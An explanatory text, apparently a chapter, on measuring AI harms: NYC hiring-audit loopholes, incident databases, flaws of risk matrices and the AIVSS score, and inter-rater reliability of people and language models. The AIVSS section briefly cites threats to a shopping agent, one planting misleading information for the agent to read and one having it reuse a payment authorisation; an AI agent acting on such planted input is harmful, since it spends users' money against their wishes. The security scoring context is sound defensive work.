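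This doesn't prove that the other companies broke the law, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that says it gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight can therefore skip the audit. Outsiders can't tell whether the employer's claim is true, and Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this uncertainty.

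The published audits are often uninformative. The law lets an employer rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, so the audit may contain little or no data on the employer's own hiring. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data, as 16% of the reports did. At least one of these audits used randomly generated scores, which don't show how the tool treats applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) traces part of the problem to the city's rules, which leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

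Missing data is an even more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the calculations left them out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* other applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate must satisfy

s/(a + x) ≤ rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x).

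Suppose another 50 applicants in the earlier example had not stated their sex. If all were women, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, depending on how many of the 50 were selected, and the impact ratio could be from 0.53 to 1.2. On this worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios that the researchers could check might really be below 0.8. If the missing applicants came from each group in the same proportions as the others, 28% might be. The researchers accept that the first assumption is unlikely, but even the second leaves a lot of doubt about audits that seem to clear a tool.

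DCWP did little to correct any of this. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper, DCWP had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached DCWP.

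DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff, a new research division and a commissioner with an early interest in algorithmic decisions. The extra staff should help with the reviews, but they will only find employers that have decided their tools aren't covered if they search for them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the regulator, which would publish them in one place and keep old versions. Some employers currently replace last year's audit with the new one at the same web address. A benefits audit law would need the same provisions, plus a rule that the sample must come from the city's own applications.

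### Why incident counts are not rates of harm

An investigation or audit covers one organisation. To look for patterns across many, researchers use collections of public reports such as the AI Incident Database, which had more than 1,200 entries by October 2025. These help assessors find hazards they might not have thought of, but they can't show how common a harm is.

One reason is that nobody knows how often people use the systems. If the number of reported incidents doubles while use triples, reported incidents per use have fallen by a third. Reports may also increase because journalists have become more interested in AI. Hoffmann warns that the database depends on journalism and therefore overrepresents incidents that are dramatic or connected with current debates. It will probably include a convincing fake video of a politician but not a few weeks' delay to a benefit payment.

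The entries also differ too much in severity to be treated as comparable units. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which harmed many families and led the government to resign, is one incident in the database. A report of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which the editors include as a near harm, is another. The database includes alleged harms too, so an entry doesn't mean that anyone has established what happened.

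Harms that build up gradually may never appear in the incident database. Hoffmann gives the examples of students who come to rely too much on AI and AI companions that damage people's relationships. These harms usually don't produce a single event to report. Rating the severity of each incident doesn't solve this problem. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the database's reports on five levels for 13 types of harm, and its lowest level, "Negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. If a newspaper reported a family's late payment but not what happened to their home, the rating could miss the most serious harm.

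### What public incidents reveal about monitoring

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the same database to study whether organisations monitor their systems. From 1,365 records they selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams, malicious misuse and other cases that had little to do with governance after deployment. They then used an automated process to search the reports and the database's fields for evidence that organisations had followed provisions of the AI Act, the NIST framework and the GDPR.

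Outsiders such as journalists, users, researchers and regulators detected 456 of the incidents, or 95%, while organisations' own monitoring detected only 24. In 77.1% of the incidents, there was no evidence of the post-market monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires. The system was recalled, suspended or removed in 57.5% of the incidents, but usually only after harm had occurred and outsiders had applied pressure.

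However, the 95% figure covers only harms that became public. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that an incident may never enter the database if the organisation fixes the fault quietly. Public reports also contain little about internal work. A journalist who writes about a wrongly refused loan has little reason to mention that the bank checks its model every month, and the automated coding would then find no monitoring. The researchers did not compare the coding with experts' judgements, but they recommend doing so.

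The study also describes the 77.1% as non-compliant with Article 72, which is too strong. No organisation had to comply with Article 72 when the paper appeared in May 2026, because the earliest of its disputed start dates was that August. Article 72 covers only providers of high-risk systems, but the study applied it to all 480 incidents, wherever they took place. The figure is better understood as the share of incidents whose public record contains no sign of monitoring.

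Mumtaz and colleagues attach most importance to the difference between incidents that organisations detected themselves and those that outsiders detected. They coded 87.5% of the first group (21 of 24) as fully or partly compliant with Article 72, against 5.3% of the second (24 of 456). But their indicator of monitoring combined keywords with the way the incident was detected, so an incident caught by internal monitoring already had some of the evidence needed to count as monitored. The comparison is therefore partly circular, and its very low p-value doesn't correct for that.

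Mumtaz and colleagues warn that 24 incidents is a small number, and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. They still suggest that organisations should put internal monitoring first. This comparison is weak support for that advice, though the advice may well be good. A better test would start from incidents that organisations had to report by law, and have investigators judge each organisation's monitoring records without knowing who had discovered the harm.

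## Turn judgements of likelihood and severity into a score

The city now has a mixed list of problems: 38 wrong flags a month, perhaps a few evictions a year, missed errors, and a much higher rate of wrong flags in one group than in others. It has to decide which to deal with first, and the usual method is to score each one.

The most common tool is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, often on scales from 1 to 5. Assessors place each hazard in a cell, and the cell's colour sets the hazard's priority. According to JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, green usually means acceptable, yellow means monitor and reduce if possible, and red means unacceptable. Many organisations also multiply the two scores. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes matrices as so common that everyone uses them without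 question.

### Labels are not quantities

The numbers on these scales are ordinal, which means that they give an order and nothing else. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. A delay of 40 days, by contrast, really is twice as long as a delay of 20. Multiplying a measured probability by a measured loss gives the expected harm, but multiplying two labels can put hazards in the wrong order:

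| Hazard | Likelihood score | Severity score | Product | Probability | Loss | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 10 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |

B has the higher product, even though A's expected harm is ten times greater. The ranking is wrong because a severity score of 5 is less than twice a score of 3, while the losses they represent differ by a factor of 100.

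Renumbering the scale can reverse the ranking of two hazards even when neither has changed. If the city calls its top severity level 10 instead of 5, the levels stay in the same order, but A now scores 20 and overtakes B.

Adding the scores works better if each step on both scales multiplies the quantity by the same amount, say ten, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original quantities. It doesn't fix this example, where both hazards add up to 7 even though two steps of likelihood are a factor of ten and two steps of severity are a factor of 100. The designer of the matrix has to choose the ranges first and work out the colours from them. JPT reports on a review of published oil-industry matrices, which found that most failed to do this consistently and that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

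### What Cox proved, and when it applies

In a mathematical analysis titled *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

A matrix with two levels on each scale shows why. Suppose probabilities and losses both run from 0 to 1, the levels divide at 0.5, every value is equally likely, and the two are independent. A quarter of all hazards then fall in the high-high cell, where expected loss is always above 0.25, and a quarter in the low-low cell, where it is always below. The ratings are certain to rank two hazards correctly only when one is from each of these cells, which is the case for one pair in eight. For example, a high-high hazard with a probability and loss of 0.55 has an expected loss of 0.30, which is less than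 the 0.43 for a hazard with a probability of 0.95 and a "low" loss of 0.45.

Hazards in the same cell can also differ enormously, a problem Cox calls range compression. The city's forecast of evictions ranged from one every 22 years to 4.6 a year. If "unlikely" covers anything below five a year, both ends of that forecast get the same score.

Cox also set a minimum standard for the colours, called weak consistency, which requires every hazard in a red cell to be a larger risk than every hazard in a green one. As the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains, one consequence is that red and green cells can never share an edge, so designers have to put another colour between them. Risk would rise along a shared edge, so a hazard just inside the red cell at the low end would be a smaller risk than one just inside the green cell at the high end.

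His harshest result concerns hazards whose frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that the more likely ones tend to do less damage. For these, a matrix can be "worse than useless", because choosing at random would give better decisions. For example, suppose the hazards in the two-level matrix each have a probability and a loss that add up to 0.75. A hazard with a probability of 0.4 and a loss of 0.35 is rated low on both scales and has an expected loss of 0.14. One with a probability of 0.65 and a loss of 0.1 is rated higher because its probability is high, but its expected loss is only 0.065. In this example, every hazard rated "medium" has a smaller expected loss than every hazard rated "low".

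Eight to Late points out that negative correlations are quite common, though not all of them do so much damage. The benefits office certainly has one, since short delays are frequent and evictions are rare. The simpler calculations assume independence, so they make the matrix look better than it is.

Cox's other criticisms apply however hazards are distributed. The ratings are a poor guide to spending because they don't account for what a safeguard costs or how much harm it would prevent. Assessors also can't rate severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain. For example, a late payment usually leads to an overdrawn account but occasionally to an eviction. Following the same instructions, one assessor might score the typical case as 2 and another might score the worst case as 5.

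### The case for keeping the matrix

Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts many of these limitations but defends matrices because they get people talking, keep a workshop on track and produce results quickly. He thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. Replying to critics including Cox, he compares studying a matrix apart from its inputs to testing a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, which doesn't reflect how people use the drug.

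Scoring hazards on a risk matrix in a workshop can quickly reveal important disagreements, such as when a caseworker gives late payments a 5 for severity and the supplier gives them a 2. But organisations mostly use the matrix to end discussion of such disagreements rather than to start it. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions, so their defenders can't point to a good record. The city could reasonably use a matrix to sort 50 hazards into those that need proper analysis and those that don't, as long as it records the reasons for each score and analyses any hazard that might cause irreversible harm, whatever its score.

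### A composite score for AI agents

Composite scores combine more than two judgements, usually with a formula that looks more scientific than a coloured grid. One example is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which rates security flaws in AI agents and comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. An assessor first rates the flaw from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard system for software flaws. The assessor then gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten features that could make the flaw more dangerous in an agent, such as autonomy, tool use and memory, and adds these up to get a second score out of 10.

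Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, used version 0.5 of the system to rate 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets AI agents shop and pay for people. Their formula is

AIVSS = (CVSS + agent score) / 2 × threat multiplier × mitigation factor.

The threat multiplier reflects how far attackers have got. It is 0.97 when a working attack exists but nobody is known to be using it. The mitigation factor is 1 when the assessor gives no credit for safeguards. (OWASP's own equation for version 0.5 has only the threat multiplier, which gives the same result in this case.)

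In one threat, an attacker plants misleading information that the shopping agent reads before the user's approval is signed. The CVSS score is 8.3 and the agent score is 6.5, so the average is 7.4. Multiplying by 0.97 gives 7.2, which is in the "High" band.

Suppose that an ordinary program with no agent features has a flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10. Averaging this with an agent score of 0 gives 5, and multiplying by 0.97 gives 4.85, which rounds to 4.9 and is rated only "Medium". Even if attackers were already exploiting the flaw, the score would be 5.0. The formula halves the score because the program has no agent features, even though the danger has nothing to do with them.

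OWASP dropped the average in version 0.8, which Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced on 19 March. The security company Spektion still gave 0.8 as the version in mid-2026. The new formula uses the CVSS score as a starting point, and the agent features fill part of the gap between it and 10:

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × agent score / 10 × threat multiplier] × mitigation factor.

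Aviv and colleagues used the old formula even though the release of the protocol they studied came out in April, after version 0.8. Applying both formulas to the same inputs gives very different ratings:

| Case | CVSS | Agent score | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading information reaches a shopping agent | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2, High | 9.4, Critical |
| An agent reuses a payment authorisation | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3, Medium | 9.3, Critical |
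| Worst possible flaw, no agent features | 10 | 0 | 4.9, Medium | 10.0, Critical |

The table uses the same agent scores for both versions, assuming they carry over, though OWASP replaced one of the ten features. The reused authorisation moves up two bands although the attack is the same. Anyone who reports an AIVSS score should therefore also give the version and the inputs.

Version 0.8 has a similar fault at the other end. If the assessor judges the safeguards to be strong, the mitigation factor is 0.67, and the flaw that scored 10 drops to 6.7. A flaw with strong safeguards therefore cannot rate above Medium, however much damage it would do if the safeguards failed. OWASP says the framework's designers agreed on 0.67 as a provisional figure, which it will adjust as organisations report how well safeguards work.

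OWASP also warns that the final scores are ordinal, and that users shouldn't average them across flaws or treat a 9.7 as worse than a 9.4. This is good advice, but the formula itself adds and multiplies ordinal scores.

### Weights and double counting

Every composite score contains weights, even if nobody mentions them. In version 0.5, giving an agent full use of persistent memory adds as much to the score as one point of technical severity. OWASP weighted the flaw and its context equally because it considered them equally important. That is an opinion, and different weights could change the ranking.

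Double counting gives some facts more weight than anyone intended. Under version 0.8, the CVSS score includes the harm to every system that the agent can reach through its tools and its links to other agents. Assessors then score the tools and the links again as agent features. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an agent's connection to internal development systems raises the CVSS score and also contributes to the maximum score for both features.

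In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) try to reduce guesswork and double counting. They ask about things a reviewer can check, such as whether anyone has tested for bias and how many people the system affects, rather than how likely a biased outcome is. They list 64 such factors. Ratings start at 1, and each relevant factor raises a rating by one step. They split any factor that could affect both likelihood and impact. "System complexity", for example, becomes the system's autonomy, which counts towards impact, and the model's complexity, which counts towards likelihood.

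Murphy and Matthews accept that some overlap will remain but argue that it matters little when factors are added together. That is true of the addition, but the next step multiplies likelihood by impact. If one fact raises both ratings from 3 to 4, the product rises from 9 to 16, compared with 12 if it raises only one of them. Still, evidence that others can check is an advantage. Murphy and Matthews also acknowledge that their framework needs testing in real organisations.

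In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) adjust likelihood times impact for context, governance, technical exposure, the deployment environment and residual risk, then run simulations to see how the total might vary. The resulting range conveys uncertainty better than a single figure would. But the simulations vary only the quantities put into them, so they won't reveal a badly chosen weight or a harm the assessors left out. With so many adjustments, it's also hard to be sure that two of them, such as context and deployment environment, don't count the same facts twice.

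### Safeguards that exist only on paper

Murphy and Matthews's final formula gives credit for safeguards:

risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5).

All three ratings run from 1 to 5. A safeguard with the top rating reduces the score to zero, whatever the harm, and even one with the lowest rating reduces it by 20%.

Before launch, the city might have rated eviction 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact. It might also have rated its safeguard 5 for effectiveness, because the rule was to release any payment after 21 days on hold. The score would then have been zero, and eviction would have dropped off the list. But the rule depended on a manager who was on leave when a family needed it. If the city had given the safeguard the lowest effectiveness rating, the score would have been 8.

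OWASP is more careful. By default it gives a safeguard no credit, and it gives full credit only if the assessor has validated the safeguard and it works consistently under real operating conditions. Canada's questionnaire is less strict, deducting 15% from a project's risk score if the project earns enough mitigation points. Whichever formula it uses, the city should publish the score before and after the deduction, along with the test that justifies the difference, so that readers can see how high the risk would be if the safeguard failed.

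### Money, health and rights

To give the benefits model a single score, the city would also have to decide how bad a mistaken payment, an illness brought on by weeks without money and a pattern of discrimination are relative to each other. Cost-benefit analysis does this by converting everything into money, usually at market prices. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, consider this a poor fit for the AI Act, which protects fundamental rights. The right to equal treatment has no market price. If the city instead asked people what they would pay to avoid a harm, it would give the least weight to the losses of the poorest people.

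Novelli and colleagues suggest adapting a formula by Robert Alexy, a legal theorist who tried to make the balancing of constitutional principles more rigorous. In a simplified form, it is

weight = (I × W<sub>x</sub>) / (C × W<sub>y</sub>).

Here *I* is how much a set of legal restrictions interferes with the AI system's purpose, and *C* is how important it is to protect the competing right in the particular case. The two *W*s are the general importance of each value. The suggested scale for *I* and *C* is 1, 2, 4 and 16. A result between 1 and 4 means the restrictions are proportionate, and a result outside that range is a reason to put the system in a different risk category.

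For the benefits model, high-risk restrictions count as 4. If the two values are equally important in general and protecting applicants' rights rates as "severe", which is also 4, the result is 1 and the high-risk category stands. If another assessor rates it just one step higher, as "major", *C* becomes 16 and the result falls to 0.25, which means the restrictions are too weak. Novelli and colleagues concede that nobody can set compulsory numbers for rights in advance, and that officials could make the same comparisons without numbers. The formula is mainly useful as a list of what officials have to justify.

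### A severe harm to a few against small benefits to many

Suppose the model lets the city pay 1,862 correct applicants a day sooner each month because it doesn't flag them, but one wrongly flagged family loses its home. If each earlier payment adds one point and an eviction subtracts 1,000, the model's net score is 862. The city could subtract 10,000 points for an eviction instead, but the score would be positive again in a city with six times as many applicants and still one eviction. With any fixed deduction, whether the eviction is acceptable depends on the size of the city, which makes no difference to the family.

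But refusing all such trade-offs would be too strict. Cities run buses so that thousands of people can get to work a little sooner, even though a bus occasionally kills someone. Most people accept this because the risk to each person is tiny, the people who bear it also benefit, and the city trains its drivers.

The benefits model doesn't meet those conditions. Its wrong flags fall heavily on people with irregular earnings, month after month. The city could also prevent most of the worst harm by ensuring that payments resume after 21 days. A day's convenience for other applicants doesn't justify a severe harm that the city can foresee and cheaply prevent.

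### Alternatives to a single score

The simplest alternative is to leave each harm in its natural units, with a range. "Between 25 and 58 wrong flags a month" tells the council much more than "risk score 12", and an auditor can later check whether it was right. Setting these figures side by side gives a profile of each option. Suppose the city is considering a higher flagging score and a rival model, and has tested all three options on the same applications:

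| | Current model | Higher flagging score | Rival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags a month | 38 | 25 | 41 |
| Errors caught a month | 60 | 48 | 57 |
| Wrong-flag rate, irregular earnings | 10% | 6% | 12% |

The rival model is worse than the current one on every line, so the city can reject it without deciding how much each line matters. Of the other two options, one leaves 13 fewer families waiting for money they are owed but lets 12 more errors through. No formula can settle that choice, but the profile shows the council the trade-off. Profiles become hard to read when there are many harms, and some harms, such as lost trust in the benefits office, have no good unit of measurement.

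Another method is to rank hazards without arithmetic. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a web tool, sorts findings by status and then by CVSS severity, because it treats CVSS scores as ranked labels. OWASP is also working on decision trees, in which the answers to a few questions lead to an action instead of a number. The city might first ask whether a harm is irreversible, and then whether anyone has tested the safeguard against it. If the harm is irreversible and the safeguard is untested, the city delays the launch. The first question outweighs all the others, so a very remote chance of an irreversible harm would rank above hundreds of month-long delays. To prevent this, the city would need to set a minimum likelihood before the question applies.

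Fixed limits are the best way to stop a good average from hiding a bad result. Novelli and colleagues describe a principle from British safety law, "as low as reasonably practicable", which divides risks into three zones. Some are intolerable except in extraordinary circumstances, whatever the benefits. Others are tolerable only if the organisation keeps reducing them until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. The rest are broadly acceptable.

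The benefits office's monitoring rules already include a suitable limit, that no group's rate of wrong flags may be more than twice everyone else's. If the city makes this a condition of launch, the current model fails by a wide margin, with a rate of 10% for people with irregular earnings and 1.1% for everyone else. The higher flagging score also fails, with 6% and about 0.8%. Before making the choice in the table, the city therefore has to improve the model, or have a second caseworker check each flag in that group before payment stops and show that the checks bring the rate of wrongly stopped payments below the limit.

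Limits have drawbacks too. Two models with almost the same results can get opposite verdicts if the limit falls between them, and nobody can prove that "twice" is the right multiple. Limits also depend on safeguards that work. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk-management software, argues that time spent debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent mapping possible accidents and checking the critical controls. For the city, that means putting a test payment on hold and checking whether the money goes out on day 21. The council should also set its limits before it sees the supplier's test results, so that it isn't tempted to choose limits the model already meets.

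## Test whether different assessors give the same score

Even a well-designed scale requires some judgement. If the caseworker and the supplier disagree about how severe a late payment is, the city's priorities depend on which of them it asks. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent scoring of the same case gives the same result. The city can measure agreement between raters by having two people score the same cases without consulting each other. It can also measure repeatability by having one person score the same cases again some months later.

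A reliable score may still lack validity, the degree to which it measures the risk or harm in question. For example, two assessors who judge a late payment only by how many days late it was will give it the same score, but both will miss the eviction that followed.

### Measure agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters each judge whether 100 AI systems are low or high risk:

| | Rater B: low | Rater B: high | Total |
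|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: low | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Rater A: high | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The two raters agreed on 91 of the 100 systems, a raw agreement of 91%. But of the ten systems that either rater called high risk, they agreed on only one. Raw agreement is high because both raters called nearly every system low risk. Someone who rated every system low risk without reviewing any of them would agree with Rater B on 95.

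Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> the expected agreement, then

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>).

If the raters had used each label as often as they did here, but at random, both would have said "low" for 0.94 × 0.95, or 89.3%, of the systems and "high" for 0.06 × 0.05, or 0.3%. The agreement expected by chance is the sum, 89.6%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, 0.014, divided by the maximum possible, 0.104, which gives about 0.13. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. With so few high-risk systems, the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.45.

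Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the raters. If about half the systems had been high risk and the raters had still agreed on 91, kappa would have been about 0.82. A low kappa can therefore mean that the raters disagree or that the cases hardly differ. Gwet's AC2, an alternative less sensitive to the mix, is 0.90 for the table above. Either the kappa of 0.13 or the AC2 of 0.90 would mislead readers on its own, so an assessor should publish the whole table.

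On a scale with more than two levels, weighted kappa treats a near miss as less serious than a wide one:

κ<sub>w</sub> = 1 − (Σ w × observed share) / (Σ w × share expected by chance).

The sums run over every pair of levels, and w is the penalty for that pair. With linear weights, the penalty is how many levels apart the two scores are. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that number, so a split between 1 and 4 gets nine times the penalty of a split between 1 and 2.

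The choice of weights can change how strong the agreement appears. Say two raters sort 100 cases into low, medium and high. They agree on 20 at each level and differ by one level on the other 40, with 10 in each of the four possible combinations. Kappa is 0.39 without weights, 0.52 with linear weights and 0.67 with quadratic ones. On a common scale, these values count as "fair", "moderate" and "substantial" agreement.

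For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases:

ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance between raters + remaining error).

The variance between raters reflects some of them being stricter than others. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) points out that an ordinary correlation ignores this. If one rater scores three cases 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1.0 even though the raters never agree, while the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 0.67. Researchers commonly treat an ICC below 0.40 as poor and one of 0.75 or more as good or excellent.

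### What happened when people scored the same cases

Raters agree very little when they have to imagine how a system might hurt someone. *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that helps people foresee the harms of applications they build on language models. Seven raters with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, then scored the 989 harms that the tool's 42 test users had listed. Three raters scored each harm, rating on a four-point scale how far they agreed that it was likely and that it would severely affect the people named. The mean weighted kappa between pairs of raters was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, so they agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance.

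Wang and colleagues averaged these scores to compare their tool with an existing guide, and found no significant difference in how likely or severe the listed harms were. With scores this unreliable, they could easily have missed a real difference.

Expertise and training don't guarantee agreement either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three certified psychiatrists each rated 360 answers that language models had given to invented messages about mental health problems, scoring eight factors from 1 to 5. The psychiatrists had a detailed rubric and had first practised on examples and discussed their differences in a 90-minute calibration session. The ICC was below 0.30 for every factor. For the severity of potential harm it was 0.186 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.27), so less than a fifth of the variation in those scores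 came from differences between the answers.

These figures may be low partly because the ICC falls when cases hardly differ. One psychiatrist's severity scores averaged 4.73 out of 5, so that psychiatrist gave most answers the same score. But much of the disagreement had a pattern. One psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4 for making the model's limits clear, and another gave 163 of those answers a 2. The psychiatrists also disagreed more over answers about suicide, where mistakes can be fatal, than over answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

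The assessors' scores for likelihood and severity had a correlation of 0.91, probably because the assessors formed one overall impression of how dangerous an answer was and recorded it twice. Multiplying the two scores in a risk matrix would count that impression twice.

The same assessor can also give different scores at different times. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 196 people who score software flaws with CVSS in their work. Nine months later, 59 of them scored two of the same flaws again, mixed with two they had not seen. Of these 59 people, 68% changed the severity rating of at least one flaw. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. The changes went in both directions, with 27 upwards and 24 downwards, which looks more like inconsistency than like people learning from experience.

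The Scope question in CVSS is whether a flaw affects anything beyond the component that contains it. For each of the five flaws the researchers examined on this question, about 60% of participants said no and 40% yes. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Another admitted to choosing an answer arbitrarily to get a low score. Participants with more years of CVSS experience were no more accurate. Those who consulted the official documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of the sample had never read it.

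Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose questions that experts find contentious, so a random selection of flaws might have produced more agreement.

The best result comes from AIVSS, the composite score for flaws in AI agents. Aviv and colleagues had one person score the threats to Google's payment protocol, then asked eight others from universities and industry to score 25 of those threats again. After two practice examples, each of the eight scored 15 threats. Of the 120 ratings, 111 (92.5%) fell in the same severity band as the first person's rating.

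### Why the results differ

| Study | What people scored | Help they had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 989 possible harms of four applications | A description of the application | Weighted kappa 0.14 for likelihood, 0.09 for severity |
| Jafari and colleagues | 360 answers about mental health | A detailed rubric and 90 minutes of training | ICC 0.186 for severity |
| Wunder and colleagues | The same software flaws, nine months apart | Documentation, if they chose to read it | 43% of ratings changed |
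| Aviv and colleagues | 25 threats to one payment protocol | 21 fixed questions and two practice examples | 92.5% in the original band |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of statistic, because the kappas are corrected for chance agreement and the 92.5% is not. For the same AIVSS ratings, AC2 is 0.98 but Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure closer to kappa, is 0.80. With only 25 threats, the 95% interval for alpha runs from 0.52 to 0.98.

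The tasks also differed in breadth. The raters in the Farsight study judged harms to all kinds of people from applications as varied as an email summariser and a maths tutor. They had to guess who would use each application, how often and for what. The AIVSS raters considered one protocol, and the researchers had already decided how its agents and tools were connected.

The AIVSS raters answered narrow questions, such as what access an attacker would need, and the researchers calculated the scores and bands from their answers. Grouping scores into bands then hid many of the remaining differences. "Medium" runs from 4.0 to 6.9, so two raters' scores could differ by almost three points and still fall in the same band. The formula also averages two scores, so a two-point disagreement about one of them changes the result by only about one point.

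The AIVSS result doesn't necessarily conflict with the CVSS study, even though an AIVSS score includes a CVSS score. The AIVSS raters used CVSS version 4.0, which no longer has the Scope question, and their threats weren't chosen for being contentious. They also scored each threat only once, so the study doesn't show whether they would give the same answers nine months later.

Narrow questions make a score more reliable, but they cannot correct a bad formula. The version of AIVSS that these raters used rates the worst possible flaw in ordinary software as only "Medium", and eight careful people would probably all give it that rating.

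*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) leaves even less to the assessor. It specifies which evidence to inspect for each safeguard, such as a configuration file or a security scan report, and how to score that evidence from 0 to 3. Fixed rules then calculate how feasible each known type of attack is. The same safeguard scores always produce the same result, which a reader can trace back to the evidence. However, two assessors may still score a safeguard differently, and any mistake in the rules will recur in every assessment.

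The benefits office could replace "How severe was this late payment?" with questions that assessors can answer from the case file. How many days late was the money? Did the family miss a rent payment? Did the landlord go to court? Someone still has to decide how much worse an eviction is than a month of arrears. At present, each assessor decides this privately in every case, but the city can decide it once and publish the decision.

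### Language models as assessors

Language models can score far more cases than people can. The AI Incident Tracker relies on one to classify reports of AI harms, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight models with two human experts on ten incidents. The experts first rated the incidents separately, and their quadratically weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act. They then discussed their differences and settled on a consensus label for each rating. Several models agreed with the consensus on severity at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but four of the eight agreed with it on the AI Act's risk levels less than would be expected by chance.

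MIT concludes that models can approach the reliability of expert reviewers. The evidence for this is thin, partly because 0.31 is a low standard. The comparison also favours the models, because it measures the experts against each other's first answers but the models against a consensus from which discussion had presumably removed some mistakes. A fairer test would compare the models' answers and each expert's first answers with a consensus reached by other people.

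The researchers then improved the instructions for the AI Act question, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on all five kinds of classification. But they wrote the new instructions after studying the models' mistakes on the same ten incidents, so the model may do worse on other incidents. MIT plans to hold some incidents back for future tests. With only ten incidents, one different answer can change the rate of exact agreement by ten percentage points.

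Models don't always repeat their own answers either. When each model classified the same incidents three times, the most consistent model gave the same answer 94% of the time on average, and the least consistent 69%.

Tempest-Walters tested repeatability with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at the setting that should make its answers vary least. The model scored 57 treatment plans for invented rheumatology patients, then scored them all again. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists had each written 19.

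| What the model scored | Same score both times | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level | 88% | 0.16 |
| Agreement with the treatment guideline | 84% | 0.79 |
| Support from evidence | 81% | 0.74 |

Risk level has the highest raw agreement and by far the lowest kappa, for the same reason as in the table of 100 systems. The model rated 52 of the 57 plans high-risk, so it would have repeated most of its ratings even if it had assigned them at random in those proportions. A set of cases that are almost all high-risk can't be used to test how well the model judges risk, so the kappa of 0.16 is not proof that it judges risk badly.

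A model can give the same score every time and still be wrong. In the same test, the model gave the specialists' plans an average of 1.95 out of 3 for evidence, slightly below the 2.11 it gave GPT-4's plans. The specialists had relied partly on evidence from outside the guideline, but the model had only the guideline as a reference. It would therefore have marked them down even if their reasons were sound, and scoring the plans a third time would not have revealed the problem.

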